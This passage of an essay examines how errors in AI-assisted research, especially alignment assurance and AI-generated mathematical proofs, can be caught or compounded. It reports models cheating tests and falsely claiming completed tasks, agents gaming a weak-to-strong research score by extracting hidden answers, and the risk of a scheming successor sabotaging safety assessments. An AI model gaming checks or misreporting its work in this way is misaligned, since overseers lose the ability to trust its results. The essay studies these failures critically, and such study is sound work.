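Backups have a different problem, which is that they may fail together. Suppose three teams each write their own version of a program, and the aircraft follows the output of the majority. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in ten billion hours. But the failures may be correlated, for example because all three teams misread the same difficult part of the specification. Butler and Finelli point out that if two versions failed together once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing would probably not reveal it. Engineers who assumed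 independence would then believe their system was over 300 times safer than it was. In an experiment with 27 versions of one program and a million test inputs, versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Very reliable systems are still possible. Littlewood and Strigini mention the American Bell system's telephone switches, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. People learned how reliable the switches were by using huge numbers of them, but engineers cannot show such reliability in advance for a new and complex system.

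The FAA therefore does not rely on testing alone. It requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, and it accepts disciplined development methods for systems too complex to test exhaustively. It also warns that numerical analysis alone is generally not enough. Littlewood and Strigini think good methods are sensible but complain that engineers have collected little evidence of how well they work. They describe the approach to aircraft software as requiring a very low failure rate, admitting that nobody can prove the software achieves it, and then certifying the software some other way.

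Past success with a method is also weaker evidence that it will work again than one might expect. Littlewood and Strigini state that if a method has worked all n times it was tried, and one began with no opinion about it, the chance that it works the next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). They were writing about software development, but the formula applies equally well to an AI system that assesses safety. After twenty correct assessments in a row, the chance that the next was wrong would still be 1 in 22.

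### When the question is whether an AI system is safe

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, makes the fullest case that mistakes by AI systems doing research could be catastrophic. The paper is about alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to. A leading plan for aligning systems far more intelligent than humans is to have AI agents do more and more of the research.

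The plan starts with an agent that developers are confident is not scheming, meaning it is not secretly and strategically pursuing a goal of its own. This agent helps them work out how to align its more capable successor, and then estimate the probability that the successor is not scheming. Bowkis and colleagues call this estimate an overall safety assessment. If it is reassuring enough, the developers deploy the successor, which helps assess the next one.

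In Mastroianni's terms, which Bowkis and colleagues do not use, each assessment is a weak-link problem and the series of assessments is a chain. If each assessment has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous agent, the chance of at least one such mistake over ten generations is about 18 per cent. A scheming agent that was wrongly cleared could then sabotage all the later assessments.

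The plan could also fail because nobody finds a method of aligning the next agent. That would be less dangerous if everybody knew it, because the developers could then stop. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with the case where the agents are honest and the research looks convincing but contains a serious error that nobody has found.

Part of the difficulty is that developers cannot put a powerful agent in a position to do serious harm and see whether it does. So they use indirect measures, such as tests of honesty, readings of a model's internal activity, and experiments on weaker models, some of them trained to misbehave on purpose. Someone then has to judge how well a good score predicts the behaviour of a more powerful agent in the real world.

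Bowkis and colleagues call such a judgement a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task. A task is fuzzy if it has no clear criteria of success, which is not always a problem. People can recognise a picture of a bus, even though it is difficult to define what makes it one. A task is hard to supervise if human judgement on it is systematically flawed, so that asking more people may only repeat the same mistake. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, without good evidence, that light travelled through this substance. Physicists gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905.

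Physics recovered because physicists could keep testing the idea and be wrong about it safely. Psychologists correct their errors less well because their hypotheses are harder to test. With a very powerful AI system, developers might discover an error only after they have deployed the system. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could be too late, so the agents would have to get the hard judgements right the first time.

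That argument is much stronger for future systems than for present ones. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models frequently state their intentions in their written reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. Researchers can still learn from mistakes with these models, but it is unclear how far those lessons will carry over to systems that are more capable than the people checking them.

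### Errors in single results and in adding them up

An individual piece of research can be wrong. If developers train an agent on systematically flawed human judgements, the agent will learn the flaws, and human reviewers will tend to miss them because they share them. Bowkis and colleagues point to false but convincing proofs and to agents that exaggerate what they have finished. When a coding task was impossible, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29 per cent of samples. Newer models have replaced both.

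These figures show that models produce misleading work, but they are weak evidence that people fail to notice it, because someone noticed and counted these cases. Bowkis and colleagues grant that many of today's errors are relatively easy to catch. They are concerned about harder tasks, for which nobody has a reliable count of errors.

The assessment can also be wrong even if every paper behind it is sound. Ten papers might each give some reason to think an agent is safe and honestly state how uncertain the result is. If each had an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten were wrong would be one in ten billion. But if they all relied on the same assumption, and it had a 10 per cent chance of being false, they would all fail 10 per cent of the time. An assessor who missed the shared assumption would be far too confident that the agent was safe.

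Some shared assumptions are easy to spot, such as when two papers use the same technique. Others may not matter until the model changes. For example, a group of papers might all assume that a model cannot manipulate its own training. If the next model learns to do that, all their conclusions become unreliable at once.

An agent could pick out the few results that matter most, so that fewer have to be combined. But the assessment would then depend on whether the agent picked the right ones, and that judgement is also hard to check.

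### Why an AI system's mistakes may be harder to spot

Human researchers also make both kinds of error, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect that AI systems' errors will be harder to catch.

The most convincing argument concerns optimisation pressure. When developers reward a system for work that people approve of, training removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the ones they miss. Suppose reviewers would notice 80 of a system's 100 mistakes, and training removes 72 of those 80. Reviewers would still miss 20 of the remaining 28 mistakes, so the share they miss rises from 20 to 71 per cent. The system is more accurate, but a reviewer who finds few errors has less reason to feel reassured.

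In that example, the number of hidden mistakes stays the same. Training does more harm if it also teaches the system new ways to be persuasive when it is wrong. Bowkis and colleagues think this could make errors steadily harder to spot, but experiments are needed to find out how much this happens.

They also expect AI systems to make mistakes that no human would make. An agent testing another model for scheming might name the file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. A human reviewer may not think to check for this. This reason seems weaker than the first, because a strange mistake can be easier to notice than a familiar one. Reviewers are worst at catching errors they would have made themselves.

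Shared origins are a more serious problem. A thousand copies of one agent have the same training and the same internal settings, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among a thousand scientists, who have read different books and argued with different people. Human scientists share fashions and biases too, so the difference is one of degree, though probably a large one.

AI agents can also write far more than people can read. An assessment might draw on thousands of results, which makes it harder to see how they depend on each other, and reviewers in a hurry miss more. Developers could decline to use research that nobody has had time to check, but a company that believes its competitors are close behind may be unwilling to wait.

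The last reason applies mainly to the future. Aligning a superintelligent system might require arguments that humans cannot follow because the arguments use unfamiliar concepts or rely on patterns found in enormous amounts of data. People would then have to accept these arguments on trust or give up their benefits.

Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to train agents for these tasks. Developers could train them on related tasks that people can check and hope the skill carries over, but this is hard to confirm without being able to judge the real task. Or they could break a hard judgement into easier ones and use other AI systems to help people check the parts, which is called scalable oversight. Some parts would still require difficult judgements, and current methods have no good way to combine the answers when their uncertainties are correlated.

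Bowkis and colleagues argue that undetected errors could lead to disaster, but they do not measure or estimate how likely that is. To find out, they suggest giving agents research questions that scientists answered too recently for the answers to be in the agents' training data. They also suggest using tasks that experts can judge but non-experts cannot, to see whether a proposed checking method helps the non-experts reach the right answer.

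### Plausible but poor work

Some AI safety researchers think that convincing but useless work, which they call slop, is more likely to cause disaster than scheming. In their scenario, a company asks its AI system how to make a much more powerful successor safe. The answer sounds excellent but does not work. The company follows it, and by the time anyone finds the mistake, the successor is out of control.

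A system this poor at research could still help build a powerful successor, even if most of its ideas for improving AI are also slop. Developers can test many proposed improvements within hours by changing the model and seeing whether its scores go up. If ninety-nine ideas fail, they can discard those and keep the hundredth. This filtering may not work for ideas whose effects take years to appear, or for safety ideas, because a failed safety idea may look exactly like a successful one until somebody relies on it.

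The same unreliable AI system could make rapid progress on capabilities, a strong-link problem where the best of many attempts counts and results are easy to check, but very little on safety assurance, where results are hard to check. This is a good reason to worry about errors even if AI systems make fewer of them each year.

Another objection is that people can make this mistake without any help from AI, as when a researcher already believes that AI is easy to control. The danger remains, but the objection suggests that better AI research would solve only part of it, since a company in a hurry can ignore good advice too.

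It would at least help if AI systems admitted when they couldn't solve a problem. A developer has a reason to stop if the system says "I don't know", but not if it produces a polished plan that is wrong. In Kirgis and colleagues' small trial, every agent had to produce a paper, which would be a very bad rule for assurance research.

### How much of the work people can check

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, an April 2025 essay that Bowkis and colleagues cite, he agrees that evaluating alignment research is a serious problem, but he thinks some kinds of research are much easier to evaluate than others.

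The easiest research to evaluate has a number that should go up, such as a model's score on a test. Much AI capabilities research is of this kind. What Carlsmith calls normal science is harder to evaluate, because researchers have to judge whether a hypothesis fits the data or whether the mathematics is right. People do this imperfectly, but they have a good record in biology and physics. Conceptual research is the hardest to evaluate, because experiments and proofs settle little and people have to rely on thinking about the question. Carlsmith includes philosophy and predictions about the distant future in this group, and he considers humanity's record there much weaker.

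Much alignment research looks to him like normal science, so he suggests automating that part first and using it to improve how people evaluate the rest. For example, AI agents could run many experiments on how well a model's behaviour carries over from tasks people can check to tasks they cannot, or on which methods of AI-assisted review catch the most errors.

Carlsmith also points out that people can evaluate the researcher as well as the research. If reviewers cannot tell whether a paper is right, they can study the AI system that wrote it, by observing how it behaves in many situations or examining its internal workings. He thinks careful observation of behaviour could be very informative, provided the system is not scheming. He is less sure how much AI help can improve a human reviewer's judgement of the research itself, and finds it hard to imagine average online workers successfully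 judging new research in string theory, however much AI help they had.

He finds some comfort in the comparison with other fields. If it is hard to tell good AI research from bad, that will slow down the automation of capabilities research and of science generally, so companies will have strong commercial reasons to solve the problem. But he thinks that errors in other fields may matter less, that capabilities research has more numbers to rely on, and that a solution that comes from automating the rest of science might arrive too late.

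Carlsmith disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues less than their titles suggest. Both think that the conceptual part is hard to check and that more research on checking is urgent. They differ over how much of the rest is as straightforward as it looks. Carlsmith's category of normal science includes many of the experiments that Bowkis and colleagues say are full of hidden judgements. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, what situation to put the model in, and how to interpret what it does. Each decision can affect whether the test provides any evidence about safety.

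Carlsmith is right that researchers can repeat most of these experiments as often as they like, and that a mistake in one usually does no damage outside the laboratory, so the experiments are much more tolerant of error than the final decision to deploy. But the good record of normal science comes largely from such repetition, often over decades, and not from getting every judgement right at the time. Automation could speed up the experiments considerably, but it could not show how the new system behaves when it has the power to do serious harm, which is the most important thing to observe.

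### Human researchers make mistakes too

Assurance research can't be free of errors, whoever does it. The alternative to an AI system is a human researcher, who may be tired, overworked or mistaken. Littlewood and Strigini made this point about robotic surgery in 1993. Human surgeons fail fairly often, so a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk to patients, even though it would fall far short of the standard for aircraft.

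The comparison depends on how people use the AI system. If human assessors wrongly clear 10 per cent of dangerous products and assessors with AI help wrongly clear 5 per cent, using AI is plainly better for any one product. But if AI also makes assessment so cheap that a company submits a hundred dangerous products instead of ten, the expected number wrongly cleared rises from one to five.

The harm from an error also depends on how much people trust the result. A developer who knows that an assessment has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong may add further safeguards or decide not to go ahead. If the developer is told that the chance is only 1 per cent, they may deploy the system without those safeguards. An AI system could therefore produce better research than humans do and still cause more harm, if people's trust in it grew faster than its accuracy. Bowkis and colleagues accept that human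 research contains errors, and their case rests on this gap between actual and apparent quality.

Carlsmith adds that doing without AI also has risks. Human alignment researchers are few and slow compared with AI systems, and if AI greatly speeds up the development of more powerful models, people working without AI help may not have time to make them safe. He would still want humans to evaluate the work where they can, and he also regards holding back the development of more powerful AI as extremely important. But if companies will build such systems anyway, refusing AI help with safety could leave everyone worse off.

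### Finding a flaw and showing that there is none

Some kinds of safety research can tolerate more error than others. Looking for flaws is close to a strong-link problem. If a hundred AI agents search an aircraft's software for a fatal bug and one finds it, the ninety-nine failures waste only time, and an engineer can confirm the bug by making the software fail. False alarms are a nuisance, but a quick check removes them. Carlsmith similarly thinks automated research could be valuable for producing evidence of danger, even if it could not show how to build a superintelligence safely.

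A hundred agents that find no flaws may all have looked in the same places, so their results do not establish that no flaws remain. An unreliable AI system can still contribute a great deal to safety if people act on the warnings they have confirmed and do not conclude that there are no flaws when it finds none.

Repairing known flaws falls in between. Suppose researchers give AI agents a list of ten ways in which a model misbehaves, and the agents manage to reduce all ten. That would be a real answer to anyone who thinks AI systems cannot do useful alignment research. It would also be rather limited evidence about the next problem, because ten successes out of ten are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent. (The rule of three gives 30 per cent, but it is only approximate for so few trials.)

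More important, somebody would already have identified the ten failures and found a way to measure them. Bowkis and colleagues worry about failures that nobody has listed, and about measures that improve while the real problem remains. A stronger test would hide some flaws from the agents and the people reviewing their work, then check whether the final assessment was still that the model is safe. Bowkis and colleagues propose something similar, in which one group has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another group tries to find them with AI help.

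When nobody can prove in advance that a system is safe enough, Littlewood and Strigini say that society can refuse to deploy it or deploy it with limited confidence. Society can also set a less demanding standard, at least early in the system's life, and openly treat this as a political decision about acceptable risk. Deploying a system without that proof can be reasonable for aircraft, because a regulator can ground the whole fleet after the first accident. Bowkis and colleagues fear that nobody would be able to intervene in this way after a misaligned superintelligence's first failure.

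## How well good results can be told from bad ones

The strong-link case for using error-prone AI systems assumes that someone can pick out the good results. If wrong results greatly outnumber right ones, even a check with a low error rate can accept more wrong results than right ones.

### What share of accepted results is true

Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 candidate results, of which 1 per cent are true. A check passes 95 per cent of the true ones and 5 per cent of the wrong ones. It accepts 95 true results and 495 wrong ones, so only 16 per cent of the accepted results are true. If the check passed only 0.1 per cent of the wrong results, it would accept about ten of them, and 91 per cent of the accepted results would be true.

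Suppose a share p of the candidates is true, and the check passes a share s of the true ones and a share f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted results that are true is then ps / (ps + (1 − p)f). The table gives this share for s = 0.95.

| Candidates that are true | 5% of wrong results pass | 1% pass | 0.1% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 49% |
| 1% | 16% | 49% | 91% |
| 10% | 68% | 91% | 99% |

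About half of accepted results are true when the false acceptance rate roughly equals the share of candidates that are true. A check that works well for a system that is right one time in ten may therefore be nearly useless for one that is right one time in a thousand.

Rejecting true results makes the accepted ones less reliable, but not by as much as accepting false results does. If the check with the 0.1 per cent rate passed only half of the true results, 83 per cent of what it accepted would still be true. Someone who can generate more candidates may not mind the loss, but it could be serious if the rejected result was the only proof of an important theorem.

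A second check with the same error rates as the first raises the share of accepted results that are true from 16 to 78 per cent, provided the two checks make their mistakes independently. It doesn't help if it accepts the same wrong results as the first.

Checks also differ in what they cost and what they miss.

| Check | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Lean | Writing the proof in Lean | A misstated theorem, or a result that is not new |
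| Human referee | Hours or weeks of an expert's time | Subtle errors, especially in long papers |
| AI reviewer | Computing | Errors that similar AI systems also miss |
| Laboratory test | Materials, equipment and time | A wrong interpretation of the measurement |
| Automatic score | Building a good measure | Anything that raises the score without solving the problem |

### What a Lean check leaves open

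Lean has by far the lowest false acceptance rate of these when the question is only whether a proof establishes the statement written in Lean. It can also check proofs that are too long for any referee. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, he released it as a Lean formalization of reportedly about 17 million lines, with a short explanatory note. Nobody will read all of that, but someone who trusts Lean needs to check only the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses.

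That examination matters because people often state theorems wrongly. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, of which 1,642 are open conjectures. Contributors have found and fixed 291 misstatements in it, about one for every 26 statements it now holds. At least 83 per cent of these arose in translating an accurate original into Lean. In other cases the original was wrong. Attempts to formalize Erdős problem 978, for example, showed that the question as written needed several more conditions.

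A few misstated problems can spoil a search for new proofs, because they may be much easier than the real ones. Suppose a system tries 1,000 open problems and solves ten that are stated correctly, plus another twenty that are easy only because they are misstated. Lean would correctly accept all thirty proofs, but the twenty proofs of misstated problems would be worthless to a mathematician who cares about the original ones.

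The maintainers of the collection use this to find errors. They regularly run AI provers on the statements, trying both to prove and to disprove them. When people inspect the results, they mostly find misstatements. The collection also includes more than 2,000 simple test statements, which should be easy to prove if the definitions are right. Human reviewers who know both Lean and the subject check each contribution, but errors still get past them.

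It helps if someone other than the prover writes the statement beforehand. OpenAI used such a statement for its best-known result. On 8 September 2026, the company said an internal model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time (Axios, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, 2026). The proof allows an outside force to act on the fluid, and establishes two of the four alternatives in the official statement of the Millennium Prize problem. *Formal Conjectures* confirms that OpenAI's Lean theorem is the collection's own statement with only technical changes.

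In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the written paper with the Lean version and found that the two proofs differ. In one place, the paper claims a bound that requires four extra derivatives of a function, but the Lean version proves a weaker bound that requires five. In another, the Lean version reaches a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues accept that Lean has established the theorem, but conclude that it has not checked the paper's argument. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong.

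In a small experiment, GPT-6 Astra received a flawed proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write the same argument in Lean, Astra returned a correct proof with the right factors. Anyone who took the Lean check as a check of the original proof would have accepted the wrong factorization.

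Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop, which no program can do in every case. So no program can translate every possible text perfectly, but we can infer little from this about how often a good one would fail on ordinary papers. An expert can check the translation of an ordinary paper against the original, but this takes up the expert time that Lean was supposed to save.

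### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's October 2026 release of 722 manuscripts included both Lean proofs and unchecked prose. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that about half of the manuscripts were unverified at release. Within days, OpenAI revised fourteen. Because of a sign error, it also withdrew three others, none of which had Lean proofs.

Three of roughly 360 unverified manuscripts were withdrawn. That is under 1 per cent, but it is closer to a minimum error rate than an estimate, because few people can have read most of the manuscripts in a few days. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran their AI reviewer, OSVerify, on eleven of the manuscripts, all OpenAI preprints, and found mistakes in every one. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main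 conclusions survived revision. Shurui Liu, who wrote the *Notes*, also helped build OSVerify, so independent confirmation would be useful.

Both figures could be right, because one counts papers that their authors abandoned and the other counts papers with any substantial mistake. Someone who wants to know whether a conjecture is true can tolerate an error that the authors can repair, but someone who wants to use an intermediate step from the paper may not be able to.

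### When proofs arrive faster than referees can read them

The other 360 or so manuscripts need human readers. If an expert needed 20 hours to referee each one, refereeing them all would take about 7,200 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work. Tao has warned that AI systems can produce proofs faster than mathematicians can review them. Nie and colleagues cite a similar warning that people who publish AI solutions without checking them shift that work onto everyone else.

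The First Proof challenge gives some idea of what refereeing involves. In its first round, in February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten problems from their own research. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Experts eventually judged about five of the model's solutions correct, and a majority of assessors accepted six from Google DeepMind's Aletheia. A reader without the right expertise would therefore have faced professional-looking proofs, about half of them wrong. Conditions were also unusually favourable for referees, because the mathematicians who set the problems already had their own proofs.

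Referees also judge things that Lean does not test. *From Solvers to Research* notes that First Proof assesses correctness, exposition and attribution separately. In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results, each with a Lean proof. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly, although OpenAI had said that the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade. The theorems could be true but less of an advance than they seemed.

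AI systems could reject most of the bad proofs before experts see them. Nie and colleagues calculate how many accepted proofs an expert must read for each valid one, which is one divided by the share of accepted proofs that are valid. They want an AI reviewer that rejects as many invalid proofs as possible while rejecting at most a small share of the valid ones.

OSVerify checks proofs with two AI agents. One divides a proof into parts and lists possible errors, and the other decides whether each error is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. Nie and colleagues tested it on 59 wrong and 35 valid solutions to First Proof problems. The last column of the table below applies their results to a harder search, in which only 1 per cent of candidates are valid.

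| AI reviewer | Wrong proofs rejected | Proofs read per valid one |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict on the whole proof | 0% | 100 |
| A vote among repeated verdicts | 36% | 68 |
| OSVerify | 58% | 45 |
| OSVerify with extra training | 62% | 40 |

The single verdict scores zero because it could not reject a useful share of wrong proofs without also rejecting too many valid ones. OSVerify is an improvement, but an expert would still read 39 wrong proofs for every valid one. Its false acceptance rate here is about 40 per cent, far above the 5 per cent that gave poor results in the first example. Nie and colleagues used weak models to imitate problems beyond a reviewer's ability. On easier competition problems, the trained version rejected 90 per cent of wrong proofs. However, they set each reviewer's threshold on the same proofs they used to measure its performance, and with 35 valid proofs the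 5 per cent limit allows only one wrongful rejection. OSVerify could easily perform worse on new problems.

Repeating an AI review may not help much. Twelve rounds of checking with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error in an early draft of an AI-assisted number theory proof from Liu and two colleagues. OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, found one. If each round had an independent 30 per cent chance of catching the error, twelve rounds would miss it only about 1 per cent of the time. The models probably missed it for similar reasons, and a different method of checking helped more than another round would have.

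### A laboratory that identified its own products

An experiment can test an AI system's prediction, but someone still has to interpret the result. In November 2023, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported in *Nature* that in 17 days their robotic A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 new materials it attempted. Robots mixed and heated the powders, and software identified the products from how they scattered X-rays.

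A group of chemists including Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave examined the products one by one and concluded in *PRX Energy* in 2024 that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They said that automated analysis of such X-ray data was not yet reliable. They also objected that the predictions gave every element its own fixed place in the crystal. Elements can share places, and many of the products were probably known disordered materials. Gerbrand Ceder, who helped lead the project, replied that a human could do a better analysis but that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

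Both sides could agree that the robots had made real powders, but they disputed what the powders were and whether they were new. If the critics are right, all 41 claims of a new material were wrongly accepted, even though each had passed a physical test. The test was weak partly because it depended on the prediction. Software that looks for the predicted crystal can easily misidentify a similar, disordered one as a match.

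### Why the top score deserves suspicion

When a check only accepts or rejects, generating more candidates does not change the share of accepted results that are true. But when the candidate with the highest score is picked, the winner becomes less trustworthy as the number of candidates grows.

Luck is one reason a method can look better than it is. Suppose 100 methods are equally good, but random error typically moves each score by about 2 points. The highest-scoring one will look about 5 points better than it is. Testing it again on fresh data removes this advantage.

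A flaw in the score is harder to deal with. Suppose 1 per cent of candidates exploit a flaw and so score higher than all the others. The chance that the winner is one of these is 1 per cent with one candidate, about 10 per cent with ten, 63 per cent with a hundred, and over 99 per cent with five hundred. Testing the winner on fresh data will not expose it if those data have the same flaw. This is the main danger in treating an outcome-gradable task as a strong-link problem, because generating more candidates raises the chance of finding a good result but also the chance of selecting one that exploits the flaw.

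### An automated researcher and its score

Wen, Qiu and colleagues show the power and the weakness of such a search in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They gave AI agents the open alignment problem of training a strong model when the only supervisor is a weaker model that makes mistakes. The problem imitates a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

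A method's score is the share of the performance gap it recovers. If the weak supervisor gets 60 per cent of answers right and the strong model would get 80 per cent after training on correct answers, a method that reaches 75 per cent scores 0.75. In the main test, a model had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best score was 0.23.

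Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem in parallel for five days, or 800 agent-hours in total. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings, and their best method reached 0.97. The run cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, which is little for that much progress. The agents had far more working time than the two people, so the comparison does not show that they were better researchers hour for hour. Some of the successful methods were ones the researchers had expected to fail.

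The agents did much better when each began with a different research direction. Otherwise, they soon converged on a few ideas, such as having a model learn from its own answers, so the nine agents produced much less variety than one would expect from nine.

The agents also gamed the score in several ways, none of which the researchers had predicted. They found accidental patterns in the data that gave away answers, and they tried many random starting points and kept the luckiest. They used the scoring service to work out some of the hidden answers, and on programming problems they found the answers directly instead of learning from the weak supervisor. When the researchers closed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting how often the agents could submit results helped only when the limit was as tight as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours.

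Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited scoring let the agents tune their methods to the test data. The score of 0.97 therefore probably overstates how good the method is, though nobody can tell by how much from the score alone. They had chosen the chatbot data for the main search because it was harder to game than their mathematics and programming data. In those two datasets, methods that relied on accidental patterns passed even a test with harder questions, because the harder questions contained the same patterns.

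Trying the methods on different problems gives better evidence. The researchers applied two of the agents' ideas from the chatbot data to mathematics and programming, adjusting the settings but not the methods. The best idea worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on programming, where the strong model's unaided guesses, on which it relied, were much less accurate.

They then tried one idea, which had scored 0.78 in the original search, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the range of random error. The method may still work, since this was a single attempt and the researchers suspect they extracted the model's preferences badly. But there is no evidence yet that the agents' large gain on small models carries over to the models Anthropic sells.

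Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in this kind of research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing good measures. That seems right, and it means the result, 0.97 against 0.23, is less general than it looks. An $18,000 search is useful only after somebody has built a score that stays accurate when the search optimizes for it, and nobody knows how to build one for hard-to-supervise tasks.

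### Which errors scientists can anticipate

The philosopher Charles Rathkopf is more optimistic about AI errors in the natural sciences. His 2025 paper, *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, is about hallucinations, which are false but plausible outputs that a model produces itself instead of copying from bad data. For example, models that generate medical images have drawn a fracture line on an unbroken bone. Rathkopf accepts that such errors are inevitable in some form, because a model that produces anything new has to go beyond its training data.

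Some hallucinations are easy to spot, such as a picture of a hand with six fingers, because everyone knows how many fingers a hand should have. At the edge of knowledge, there may be no such background knowledge to compare against. Discarding everything that looks unlike the training data is a poor solution, because a real discovery may also look unlike it. In one experiment on artificial data, a filter of this kind removed 95 per cent of hallucinations, but in scientific use it might also discard the most valuable results.

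Rathkopf calls an error corrosive if it meets two conditions. First, it changes the conclusions scientists draw and isn't a deliberate simplification, such as a frictionless surface. Second, nobody can tell when it is more likely to happen. An error that scientists can anticipate is much less harmful, even if they can't prevent it, because they know where to be careful.

His main example is AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the structure of proteins and other molecules, which sometimes predicts a neat structure for a part of a protein that has none. DeepMind limits such errors in two ways. During training, it penalises structures that break the laws of physics, such as those with two atoms too close together. The model also gives each part of its prediction a confidence score, which it learned to do from structures that scientists measured in experiments. Parts with low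 confidence look like loose noodles on the screen, which discourages biologists from reading much into them.

A confidence score can make a set of predictions much more useful without correcting any of them. Suppose 730 out of 1,000 predictions are right, and the score splits the 1,000 into a group of 600 in which 95 per cent are right and a group of 400 in which 40 per cent are right. A biologist can then rely on the first group and test the second in the laboratory.

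GenCast, a weather model from the same company, instead produces many forecasts from different random starting points, and meteorologists trust the features that most of them share. In tests, the spread among its forecasts closely matched the size of its errors. Comparing forecasts with each other can reveal errors that vary from run to run. But if every run contains the same error, the forecasts will agree and the error will look like a reliable prediction, so checking forecasts against the actual weather is essential.

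Rathkopf attributes to the philosopher Eamon Duede the objection that this matters little, because AI only suggests hypotheses and experiments decide whether they are true. This is the strong-link view, and it fits a laboratory that tests every candidate anyway. Rathkopf replies that people often act before any test is possible. Backcountry skiers already use GenCast's forecasts to decide where it is safe to go, and they need to know how reliable a forecast is before the weather arrives.

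Rathkopf's examples are also unusually favourable. Weather forecasters find out every day whether they were right, and biologists have spent decades measuring protein structures, so both can see how often a confident prediction turns out to be wrong. He leaves open whether general-purpose models can become as reliable, and he excludes pure mathematics from his account. A scientist who asks a chatbot for a new theory gets an answer that may sound just as confident, but has no similar record of how often such answers are wrong.

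## Whether errors are corrected or build up

Every check lets some wrong results through. Mastroianni expects them to do little harm, because scientists will forget them as they forgot Newton's alchemy. He is probably right about most of them, since scientists ignore most results. In psychology, nearly 40 per cent of articles get no more than five citations in their first three years, according to *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science*. Errors in those articles waste their authors' time but mislead almost nobody else.

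*A Social Psychological Model of Scientific Practices* similarly treats an invalid finding as unimportant if everyone ignores it. Serious damage comes when a field accepts such a finding as fact, as happened with the claim that stress causes ulcers, because researchers may then spend years and large grants building on it. So for the strong-link view to hold, the bad results that disappear have to include the famous ones.

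### Citations after a failed replication

*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) covers 80 papers whose experiments had been repeated by three replication projects. The papers came from leading psychology and economics journals and from *Nature* and *Science*. By the end of 2019, those that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more a year. The gap did not close after the failures became public. In a sample of later papers that cited the failed findings, only 12 per cent mentioned the failure.

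Experts who bet on the replications beforehand predicted fairly well which ones would fail, so the journals' reviewers could perhaps have done the same. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting, although they say their data cannot show this. If they are right, the results that attract the most attention would be less reliable than average, and attention would not always go to the best work.

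In *nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024), a blog post named after the paper, the statistician Andrew Gelman complained that the study's press release said failed papers were cited "153 times more", when the true figure was 153 extra citations. He also agreed with a correspondent, Carol Ting, that it is a mistake to sort papers into replicable and nonreplicable by whether a single replication reached statistical significance.

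A much larger project supports that complaint. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) retested claims from 164 papers and found that 49.3 per cent of them replicated by the usual test of significance. Across thirteen criteria, the figure ranged from 28.6 to 74.8 per cent. Many papers would therefore have changed groups if Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had chosen another criterion.

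Commenters on Gelman's post raised two other possibilities. The first is that replicators may prefer to repeat papers that are both famous and doubtful, which would create a link between fame and failure in the sample even if none existed in the whole literature. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy partly address this by choosing projects with objective rules for selecting papers. The second is that surprising results are more likely to be flukes and also attract more readers. This could happen without anyone lowering their standards, but readers would still be paying more attention to the wrong findings.

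Wrong findings may not generally get more citations than right ones. In systems biology, reproducible models from 2013 to 2020 got about 3.4 more citations on average than models that others could not reproduce, according to *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations*.

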